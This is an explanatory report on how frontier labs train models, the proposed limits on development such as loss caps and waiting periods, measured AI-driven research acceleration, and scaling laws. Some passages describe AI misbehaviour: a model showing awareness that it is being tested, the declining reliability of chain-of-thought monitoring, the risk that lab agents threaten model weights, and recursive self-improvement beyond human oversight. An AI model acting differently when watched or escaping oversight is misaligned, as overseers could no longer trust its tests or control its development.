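Researchers spend much of their time on small training runs. In an ablation, they train two small models that differ in one respect, such as the mixture of data, and compare the losses. They then repeat the comparison at several sizes. If the advantage holds or grows with size, they add the change to the recipe for the main run. They also use these runs to forecast the loss of the full-sized model. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describes small teams that pursue falsifiable goals over short periods and measure every change.

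Meta applies the idea to whole models, calling the Muse series a "scaling ladder". It reported that Muse Spark matched its predecessor, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. But small runs can miss problems, such as Arcee's trouble with experts that stopped receiving tokens, that may appear only when a team trains the full-size model.

### The main run and post-training

A large pretraining run uses tens of thousands of chips. At each step, the chips process different parts of a batch, combine their results and update the weights, so one slow connection can hold up all the others. This is harder to manage when a cluster spans several buildings. Meta (2026) describes a network called backend aggregation, which connects GPUs across the Prometheus cluster's buildings and can also link different regions.

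Chips also break. If each GPU failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 83,000 would have a failure about every half hour. Engineers therefore save copies of the model at intervals and keep spare machines, so that they lose minutes of work instead of weeks when a chip fails.

Post-training follows pretraining. Meta described the gains from reinforcement learning on Muse Spark as smooth and predictable. Gains like that would let a lab plan its spending on post-training much as it plans pretraining. But predictable scores on existing tasks don't guarantee that a model will handle new kinds of work.

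### Internal use, testing and security

A lab's own staff are usually the first to use a new model, and their work with it can speed up development of the next one. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Internal use therefore carries risks even if the model is never released to the public. Anthropic recently postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

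Testers look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before and during deployment. Meta tested Muse Spark under its own safety framework and brought in Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo found that the model often showed awareness that it was being tested, according to daily.dev. This awareness weakens the evidence from any safety test, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Outside evaluators also need enough access to find problems the lab has missed. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let the safety nonprofit METR assess its models and safety practices.

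Security staff have to protect the weights from thieves, careless employees and the lab's own AI agents. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on clusters with tightly restricted access. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, many from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than a hundred others. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It is unclear from that total how many of the issues could have exposed a model's weights.

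Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed these measures on November 30, 2026, and said the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) hadn't improved enough by then. Small-scale research continued. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", since leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

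### What the labs say they are building

The five largest Western programmes have different stated goals, and only some of those goals match the definition of superintelligence as AI that beats large groups of experts at almost everything.

Anthropic's stated aim comes closest. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", equivalent to ten million people who could each win a Nobel Prize in any field. That is 500 times the number of experts in DeepMind's thought experiment. He thought all the leading companies were trying to build it.

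OpenAI says in a statement of its plans that its first goal is an automated AI researcher that speeds up research and increasingly takes it over. The company also supports an international organisation that could slow development when necessary. Its more recent statements emphasise human control, and it has said that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose that control.

Google DeepMind's researchers have precisely defined superintelligence in a research paper, not as a corporate target. Hassabis has talked more about the consequences, telling Fortune (2026) that abundance from AI would lead to a "kind of new renaissance", though he also expected a shake-out.

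Microsoft's version is deliberately narrower. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) proposed systems that specialise in particular fields, have limited autonomy and remain subordinate to people. His example was medicine, where a Microsoft system had solved 85% of a set of difficult published cases. A system that excelled only at diagnosis wouldn't be superintelligent in DeepMind's sense. Suleyman argues that specialised systems would be easier to control, which is plausible if their abilities stay narrow. But Microsoft also trains general reasoning models, and in June 2026 Suleyman expected the compute used for frontier training to grow a thousandfold within three years. Models trained on that scale may not remain specialists.

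Zuckerberg still speaks of "personal superintelligence". According to Asianet Newsable, he contrasts it with rivals' interest in automating office work, and rejects their calls for a slowdown because he thinks normal engineering safeguards will be enough. Meta's hardware could serve either goal, since an assistant for billions of people would also need a great deal of compute.

### OpenAI's limits based on loss

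In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs agree on common limits based mainly on pretraining loss. The labs would choose a loss that none of their models should go below until researchers had reached a specific safety milestone. The labs would then set a lower limit and a new milestone. Labs normally keep their losses secret, but Pachocki published OpenAI's to encourage others to do the same.

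The first milestone would concern monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Labs now rely heavily on the reasoning that models write before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that reading this reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only a model's actions and answers. The method has become less reliable as models have improved, so Pachocki gave developing a successor as an example of a suitable milestone.

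A limit on loss is practical because labs can forecast loss, so they would usually know before a training run started whether the model was likely to exceed the limit. It would also cover progress from more efficient algorithms, which a lab could use to keep advancing under a cap on training compute.

Comparing losses between labs is much harder. Each lab uses its own data, and OpenAI measures its losses on its own computer code, which competitors can't see. Labs also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, with a total loss of 240. If one lab divides the passage into 240 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses are 1.0 and 1.2. The labs could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but they would still need to use the same test passage. Someone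 could train on the passage if it were published, and if an independent body kept it secret, the labs would have to let that body test their unreleased base models.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The later model was far more capable, mainly because of post-training and reasoning. A lab could therefore obey the limit and still make large advances. Pachocki acknowledged this weakness and the difficulty of comparing labs. He added that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, and that small improvements near that floor might bring large gains in ability.

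Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low loss doesn't prove that a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief raised the point about comparability, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI also hadn't suggested where to set the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, as *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) noted. For now, loss seems more useful as a warning sign that labs report alongside other tests than as a limit that a regulator could enforce.

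### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wants US law to make labs wait about 60 to 90 days after a large increase in capability before using the new model to improve the abilities of future frontier models. People would study how the model behaved during the wait, and an agency could extend it. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model develops its successor without human involvement. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

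Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which it waits 14 days after training ends before using a model that advances the frontier for research on future models' capabilities. Staff can use the model for safety and security work during that time, once they have judged it safe for internal use.

The wait is one of five parts of Amodei's plan for legislation. The others are risk assessments before a lab trains a model, uses it internally or releases it; independent testing and audits; evaluators with nearly the same access as employees; and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. Authorities could stop a lab from training or using a model that doesn't meet those standards.

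A waiting period is simpler to define than a common measure of loss, but it would delay progress by less than its full length. A lab could keep working on the next model with help from the previous one, and would lose only the extra help the newest could have given. The rule would also depend on a clear boundary between safety research and capability research, which often use the same methods. For example, a way to make a model follow instructions more reliably could serve both.

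Some critics think the plan goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei had paid little attention to who would control the regulators, and that rules written for companies with large legal teams would protect the existing leaders. Freedom Bunker also passed on the complaint that Google wasn't slowing down, having released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

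Others consider it far too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, which he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed in a bill. Amodei opposes a general pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build such AI first.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supported most of the plan but worried about enforcement. He argued that a lab could satisfy a reporting rule without revealing much, and that outside evaluators still don't have the full access labs promised them, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. The waiting period would raise a similar problem, because inspectors would need to see how a lab uses its models internally to check compliance.

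### Altman's three endgames

Limits and waiting periods are based on the assumption that several competing labs will continue to exist. In October 2026, Altman discussed with OpenAI's staff who might ultimately control the development of superintelligence. The Information first reported the discussion in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, and the other published accounts rely on that article.

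One possibility is an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would audit the most powerful AI systems before release and oversee how much compute the world uses. Labs would remain separate. Altman reportedly prefers this option.

Another proposal is the "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis, in which the main labs would merge or do their research through one international organisation similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory. The labs would no longer have a commercial reason to rush, but a single organisation would control the most advanced AI.

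Altman named the third the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, the first developer to achieve recursive self-improvement would gain so much economic power that it could cut off its rivals' supply of chips. Altman compared this to melting everyone else's GPUs. He called the outcome "terrible" and said he had included it only for completeness.

Infobae reports that OpenAI plans to decide within a year which path to support. Altman also told staff that the company must not lose ground, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. That position makes the third outcome harder to rule out, because every lab that fears falling behind has the same reason to keep going.

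A more modest form of cooperation may come sooner. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are working on a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, an industry body modelled on the private regulator of American stockbrokers, and expect to launch it in late 2026 or early 2027. Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would shield the three largest labs from smaller competitors.

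## How AI that does AI research could speed up progress

Amodei proposed the waiting period because of a loop in which a lab's newest model helps build the next one and the work speeds up each time. The loop is possible because most AI research happens on a computer. Suppose a lab wants its next model to learn more from each token. An AI agent suggests a change to the algorithm that adjusts the weights, then writes the code, tests the change on small models, watches the runs for faults and judges the results. If the change helps, the lab uses it to train the next large model. That model then helps with the next round of research. It may have better ideas, write code with fewer bugs, or cost less to run, so that the lab can afford more copies.

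Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI used the list in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how its researchers use AI, and noted that a failure at any point can hold up the whole process. An agent that writes code a hundred times faster than a person won't speed up research much if someone still has to spend a week deciding whether to trust the results.

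### Assistance, automation and self-directed improvement

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for very different degrees of AI involvement. Lab staff already routinely use AI for assistance, choosing the questions themselves, giving tasks to agents and checking the results. Under full automation, AI would carry out every step of a project, including choosing the experiments, but people would still set the aims and decide whether to train a successor. In self-directed improvement, the AI would make those decisions too. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki calls a process with no human oversight "full recursive self-improvement" and considers it something to avoid.

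The speed of the loop depends mostly on how much of the work AI does, not on who makes the decisions, which is what determines human control. A fully automated lab whose staff approved each new model could therefore move almost as fast as one where AI made those decisions, unless the approvals took a long time.

Genewein and colleagues count several existing techniques as weak forms of AI improving AI. Programs already search for better network designs and training settings, and AI helps to design chips. In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs, an automatic test scores them, and the system builds on the best ones. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that accounts for most of the arithmetic in training a model. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is the theoretical extreme. It is a program that would rewrite itself only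 after proving that the change is an improvement. It would need complete knowledge of itself, and it would miss improvements that can't be proved. Labs rely on tests instead of proofs, so the improvements they find are only as reliable as those tests.

### Designs, data and division of labour

One generation of AI can improve the next through designs, data or division of labour, and Genewein and colleagues compare each of these to a way people became more capable. Designs, which they compare to genes, include a model's architecture, training algorithm and chips, and determine how much ability a given amount of compute and data can produce. Human genes change too slowly to explain much recent progress, but AI can edit its own code quickly, so design changes could matter far more for machines than genetic changes have for people.

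Data is more like culture, in that a proof, a software tool or a well-explained solution saves the next user from repeating the effort. A lab can train its next model on such work. It can also give the work to its current model, through a search tool or in the prompt, and benefit without waiting for a training run.

Division of labour frees resources for other work. Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming or hunting. In a collective of AI agents, specialists that needed less compute for the same work would free compute for more specialists, which could take on even narrower jobs, and this reinvestment creates a feedback loop. A lab that only adds agents within a fixed budget gets a single gain, which coordination overhead eventually cancels out. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this channel will be important, because today's agents specialise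 so little.

### A simple model of acceleration

A short calculation shows why the same loop could either speed up or slow down. Let *A* be the efficiency of a lab's software, so that when *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. Let *R* be all the research the lab has done so far, and suppose that

*A* = *R*^*r*.

The number *r* is the return on research. The model also assumes that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to *A*, and that the lab buys no more chips.

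To double *A*, the lab has to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but the lab is now working twice as fast. The time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last and takes 0.71 times as long, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows. If *r* is 1, the pace is steady. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes a year.

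| | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 months | 12 months | 29 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 3.3 years | 10 years | 53 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With *r* at 2, any number of doublings would take the lab less than three and a half years, after which the software would be infinitely efficient. This is the mathematical "singularity" that gave the popular term its name, and Ray Solomonoff discussed it in connection with self-improving AI in 1985. No physical process grows like that for long, and Genewein and colleagues expect friction to slow the growth into an S-shaped curve well before the singularity, though nobody knows how soon.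 The model can therefore show whether progress speeds up at first, but can't be used to predict the level at which it stops.

A low *r* doesn't rule out a burst of progress either. If a lab went from a few hundred human researchers to the equivalent of several hundred thousand, its research could speed up at once and would then slow gradually from that much higher speed.

### Estimating the return on research

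Nobody can measure *r* directly, but when efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the logarithm of efficiency's yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of research effort's. Genewein and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and cite a newer estimate of sixfold. They estimate that the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. If compute for research has grown as fast, *r* is log 3 ÷ log 4, or about 0.8, with the lower efficiency estimate and log 6 ÷ log 4, or about 1.3, with the higher one.

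So two reasonable readings of the same decade lead to opposite conclusions about whether the loop would accelerate. The estimate also depends on the input, and counting researchers instead of chips would give a higher *r*, since labs haven't quadrupled their staff every year.

Research can also get much harder while *r* stays high. Chip research staff, for example, has grown 18-fold since the 1970s, while compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year. Over 45 years, those figures imply an *r* of about 6, so each doubling of compute per dollar took only about 12% more research than the last. This didn't lead to runaway progress, because faster chips couldn't replace the engineers who designed them. AI that does AI research would remove that limit.

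### The need for experiments

The main objection to the model is that twice as many AI researchers wouldn't do research twice as fast, because they would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Suppose that doubling the AI workforce, with the compute for experiments fixed, multiplies research speed by only 2^α, where α is less than 1. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(1/*r* − α) times as long as the last. If α is one half, *r* has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. If *r* were 1.3, each doubling would take about 20% longer than the one before.

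In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far research labour can replace compute, using data from four leading labs. Their two statistical models gave opposite results. In the basic model, labour and compute were substitutes, so a lab short of chips could make up for it with more researchers. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier AI models, they were complements, so extra researchers were of little use without extra compute.

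How much a limited supply of chips slows research depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If small models are enough to test an idea, more efficient software lets a lab run more tests on the same chips, which eases the bottleneck. If the test needs a model close to the size of the newest one, it takes more computing power as models grow. Labs run both kinds of test, because they develop most ideas on small models but some faults appear only at full size.

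More chips would help, but a lab can't speed up their manufacture at will, even with better software. Genewein and colleagues point out that better researchers might need fewer experiments, because they would choose more promising ones. This is probably the best reply to the objection that chips would limit progress, but it depends on judgement, which today's agents are weakest at. Davidson and colleagues (2026) use a growth model to study the wider question of the economic conditions under which automating AI would lead to an explosive rise in machine intelligence.

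Compute for experiments already appears to be scarce at OpenAI, judging by the company's records. In August 2026 new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the hardware, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had experiments waiting. OpenAI describes compute as a limit on progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear.

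### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a broader case against runaway progress in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026. He argues that recursive self-improvement requires a loop that closes, amplifies itself and doesn't lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, and progress over the next few years to be more linear than exponential.

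Part of the friction arises because the research that is easy to automate is narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as the loss on a test set, while the best human researchers make many changes work together without damaging anything else. Lambert estimates that in post-training, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1–3% of performance. Lambert also remembers that people were excited about AutoML when Lambert was a doctoral student. They expected it to automate the design of models, but it never changed researchers' jobs.

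Lambert's other main argument concerns parallel work. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents. Some can make use of 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

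times as fast. When AI handles half the work, even infinitely fast agents can only double the overall speed. Company politics adds a further delay, because managers will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute.

Events since March have weakened the point about finding enough tasks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. OpenAI's September count of concurrent agents included those that other agents had started, so a person doesn't have to think up every task. But the numbers don't show how much each extra agent contributed, and Amdahl's law applies whether people or agents assign the tasks.

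### OpenAI's targets for an automated researcher

In 2025 OpenAI set itself the goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On September 6, 2026, it announced that it had reached this goal by its own measurements. It now aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would set its own research questions and work with less supervision, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

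AI agents have become a large part of OpenAI's workforce. Until June 2026, they ran for fewer total hours than people in the research organisation worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. In October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from just over $600 in August, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 a day.

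Success rates are more useful than running time, which is a poor measure of results. OpenAI's November update to *Research acceleration* estimates that, between March and October, the share of tasks agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These figures are somewhat at odds with the September announcement, since an intern that fails at about two-thirds of day-long tasks when working alone needs a lot of attention. In the earlier figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The improvement may partly reflect a change in which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

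Success varies widely by type of work:

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The weak entries matter for the loop because reinforcement learning needs a constant supply of new environments, and a lab can't run a new kind of model without code to serve it. Staff also complained about poor judgement, poor experiment planning, and work that looked finished but contained mistakes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

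Evidence about ideas is scarcer, but it bears more directly on the 2028 target. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes another whose idea worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. A handful of interviews can't establish a trend, but nobody had reported contributions like these two months earlier.

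A survey of 101 staff gives a rough idea of how much they value the agents. The median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 30% of the team's compute. The lower figure for compute fits the view that chips are scarcer than staff.

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell unusually fast in 2026. In a footnote to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and "only in a smaller part to automation", though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He also thinks that as it becomes harder to tell what models are doing, a lack of confidence in monitoring may limit progress more than a lack of research ability.

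### Anthropic's measured acceleration

The nonprofit METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

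METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was advancing research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. The acceleration is the best evidence so far against a strict compute bottleneck, since it happened without a matching change in the growth of compute. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, so the result doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

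Staff gave a much higher figure for their own productivity, about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because it came partly from quick polls on Slack. Even so, Amdahl's law can reconcile that figure with a much smaller gain for the company. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the speed of progress, progress is about 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI. A twelvefold speed-up would have that effect if it applied to only 48% of the work. Making the agents faster still would then raise the total to at most about 1.9 times, so any large further gain would have to come from automating more kinds of work.

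The doubling could be an overestimate. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could explain the data as a single jump with the Mythos model, and that adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

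Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made the work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR takes no payment from the companies for such work, though they give it free use of their models. It contradicted Anthropic by concluding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

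OpenAI's published figures show a smaller change. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year on an internal capability index since August 2025, 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured across the field from late 2024. The two indexes use different benchmarks. OpenAI may be getting less from AI than Anthropic is, or the measures may not be comparable.

METR saw no major algorithmic, compute or data obstacle to continued progress over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the investigation.

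### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

Forecasts of how soon AI will match people differ by decades. Earlier in the year, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever, had predicted that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* quotes him as saying on November 13 that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes his prediction that by 2030 AI will at least equal the best human experts in every field.

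Patel changed his mind largely because AI had advanced so suddenly in mathematics. Pachocki also draws a comparison with mathematics, where an OpenAI model with a slightly lower loss than its predecessor began to solve problems that mathematicians on the staff had thought about for years. Deep learning also has a history of simple ideas that researchers overlooked for a long time, so Pachocki thinks a similarly rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

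The comparison with mathematics is strongest for ideas that a lab can test with little compute. A computer can check a proof without training a model, but a lab may need a large training run to find out whether a new pretraining method works. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

The researcher Ege Erdil has been far more sceptical of fast timelines. An interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu on the Dwarkesh Podcast opened with the claim that AGI would take another three decades. They argued that even reasoning models lacked the intelligence of animals, and gave reasons not to expect explosive growth. They spoke before the 2026 measurements at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the interview doesn't show how either of them would interpret that evidence.

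## How model size and training compute turn into capability

Faster research would give labs better training methods, but it wouldn't necessarily let them build superintelligence with small models. The largest-model claim is that superintelligence will need models whose size and training compute are at or near the maximum available at the time. The claim is about individual models, so it would be false if a lab built a superintelligent collective from millions of copies of a mid-sized model, even if running them took one of the world's largest data centres. It is more plausible for the first superintelligence than for later ones, because reaching a given level of ability takes less compute as methods improve.

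### The case for the largest models

Loss has fallen along a smooth curve as labs have trained larger models on more data, so a lab that can afford a bigger run can expect a better base model. Models with lower loss have also repeatedly shown abilities that nobody specifically trained them for. Pachocki distinguishes creating a model's abilities, which he thinks happens mainly in pretraining, from eliciting them with prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If he is right, a lab with a weak base model will struggle to make up the difference in post-training.

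Better algorithms don't obviously help smaller labs catch up. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, every lab that knows about it gets the same gain, and the lab with the most chips can still train the best model.

This argument supports the idea that the largest models will usually be the most capable, but it doesn't show that only they could reach the threshold for superintelligence. A mid-sized model could be less capable than the largest one and still reach that threshold.

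### Scaling laws and the Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameters, training tokens or training compute. Researchers find it by training many small models and fitting a curve to the results. The online textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* describes the curve as nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes over many orders of magnitude. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues published an influential early version in 2020. They concluded that a lab with more compute should use most of the increase to train a larger model and add comparatively little data.

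Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, most of them far smaller than today's, and fitted the formula

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*.

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss remaining with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. Hoffmann's team concluded that labs should increase parameters and tokens in roughly equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about the same compute but had four times as many parameters and far less training data. Since then, training compute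 has been a better guide to a model's strength than parameter count.

The constants DeepMind published are now out of date. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from one of the paper's charts and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. The table compares the published and re-estimated constants for a model of Chinchilla's size and for one with ten times the parameters and tokens.

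| | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| *A* and *a* | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| *B* and *b* | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Loss with 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Fall in loss | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The larger model needs a hundred times the compute, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 6 × 10²³. With the corrected constants, its loss is only about 4% lower. (Labs have changed their architectures and data since 2022, so neither column describes a current frontier model.)

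The loss falls by only 4% in this example because most of it is the floor, *E*, which no amount of training can remove. The part above the floor falls by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069. If a lab divides its compute well between parameters and tokens, each halving of that part takes about 50 times as much compute.

Small differences per token also add up over a long passage. If the average loss per token falls by 0.088, the correct version of a 100-token passage becomes more than 6,000 times as probable. A small fall in average loss can also come from a large improvement on a few tokens. Suppose one token in every hundred is hard to predict, such as the one that begins the key step of a proof. If a model raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 50% and does no better on the other 99, its average loss falls by only 0.04.

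According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for training models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team used the idea of compression to think about how training leads to capability. A model can predict unseen text well only if it has found structure in text, so the team expected small falls in loss to bring disproportionately large changes in behaviour.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* has the most detailed public evidence of what lower loss brings. It gives the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as held out from training. Pachocki calls the loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and one divided by the perplexity is the typical probability (strictly, the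 geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct token.

| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
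| A model OpenAI tested on open problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to be transformative |

The probabilities in the third column rise slowly, but the gains compound over many tokens. The model at 0.76 would assign the correct version of a 100-token piece of code a probability about ten billion times as high as GPT-3.5 did.

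OpenAI left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because, given their training data, how well they predict code is a poor measure of their general ability. GPT-2 set a new record for low loss on older collections of text and was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-4's ability to reason in writing prompted OpenAI to develop that ability further, which led to today's reasoning models. This is a good example of what Pachocki means by eliciting an ability that pretraining has created.

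### METR's analysis of the acceleration

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit, though it appears on the chart. At the faster rate, loss would take roughly five or six months to fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 window.

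Under a scaling law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each annual fall is smaller than the last. For the annual falls to get larger, compute has to grow faster than before or methods have to improve faster.

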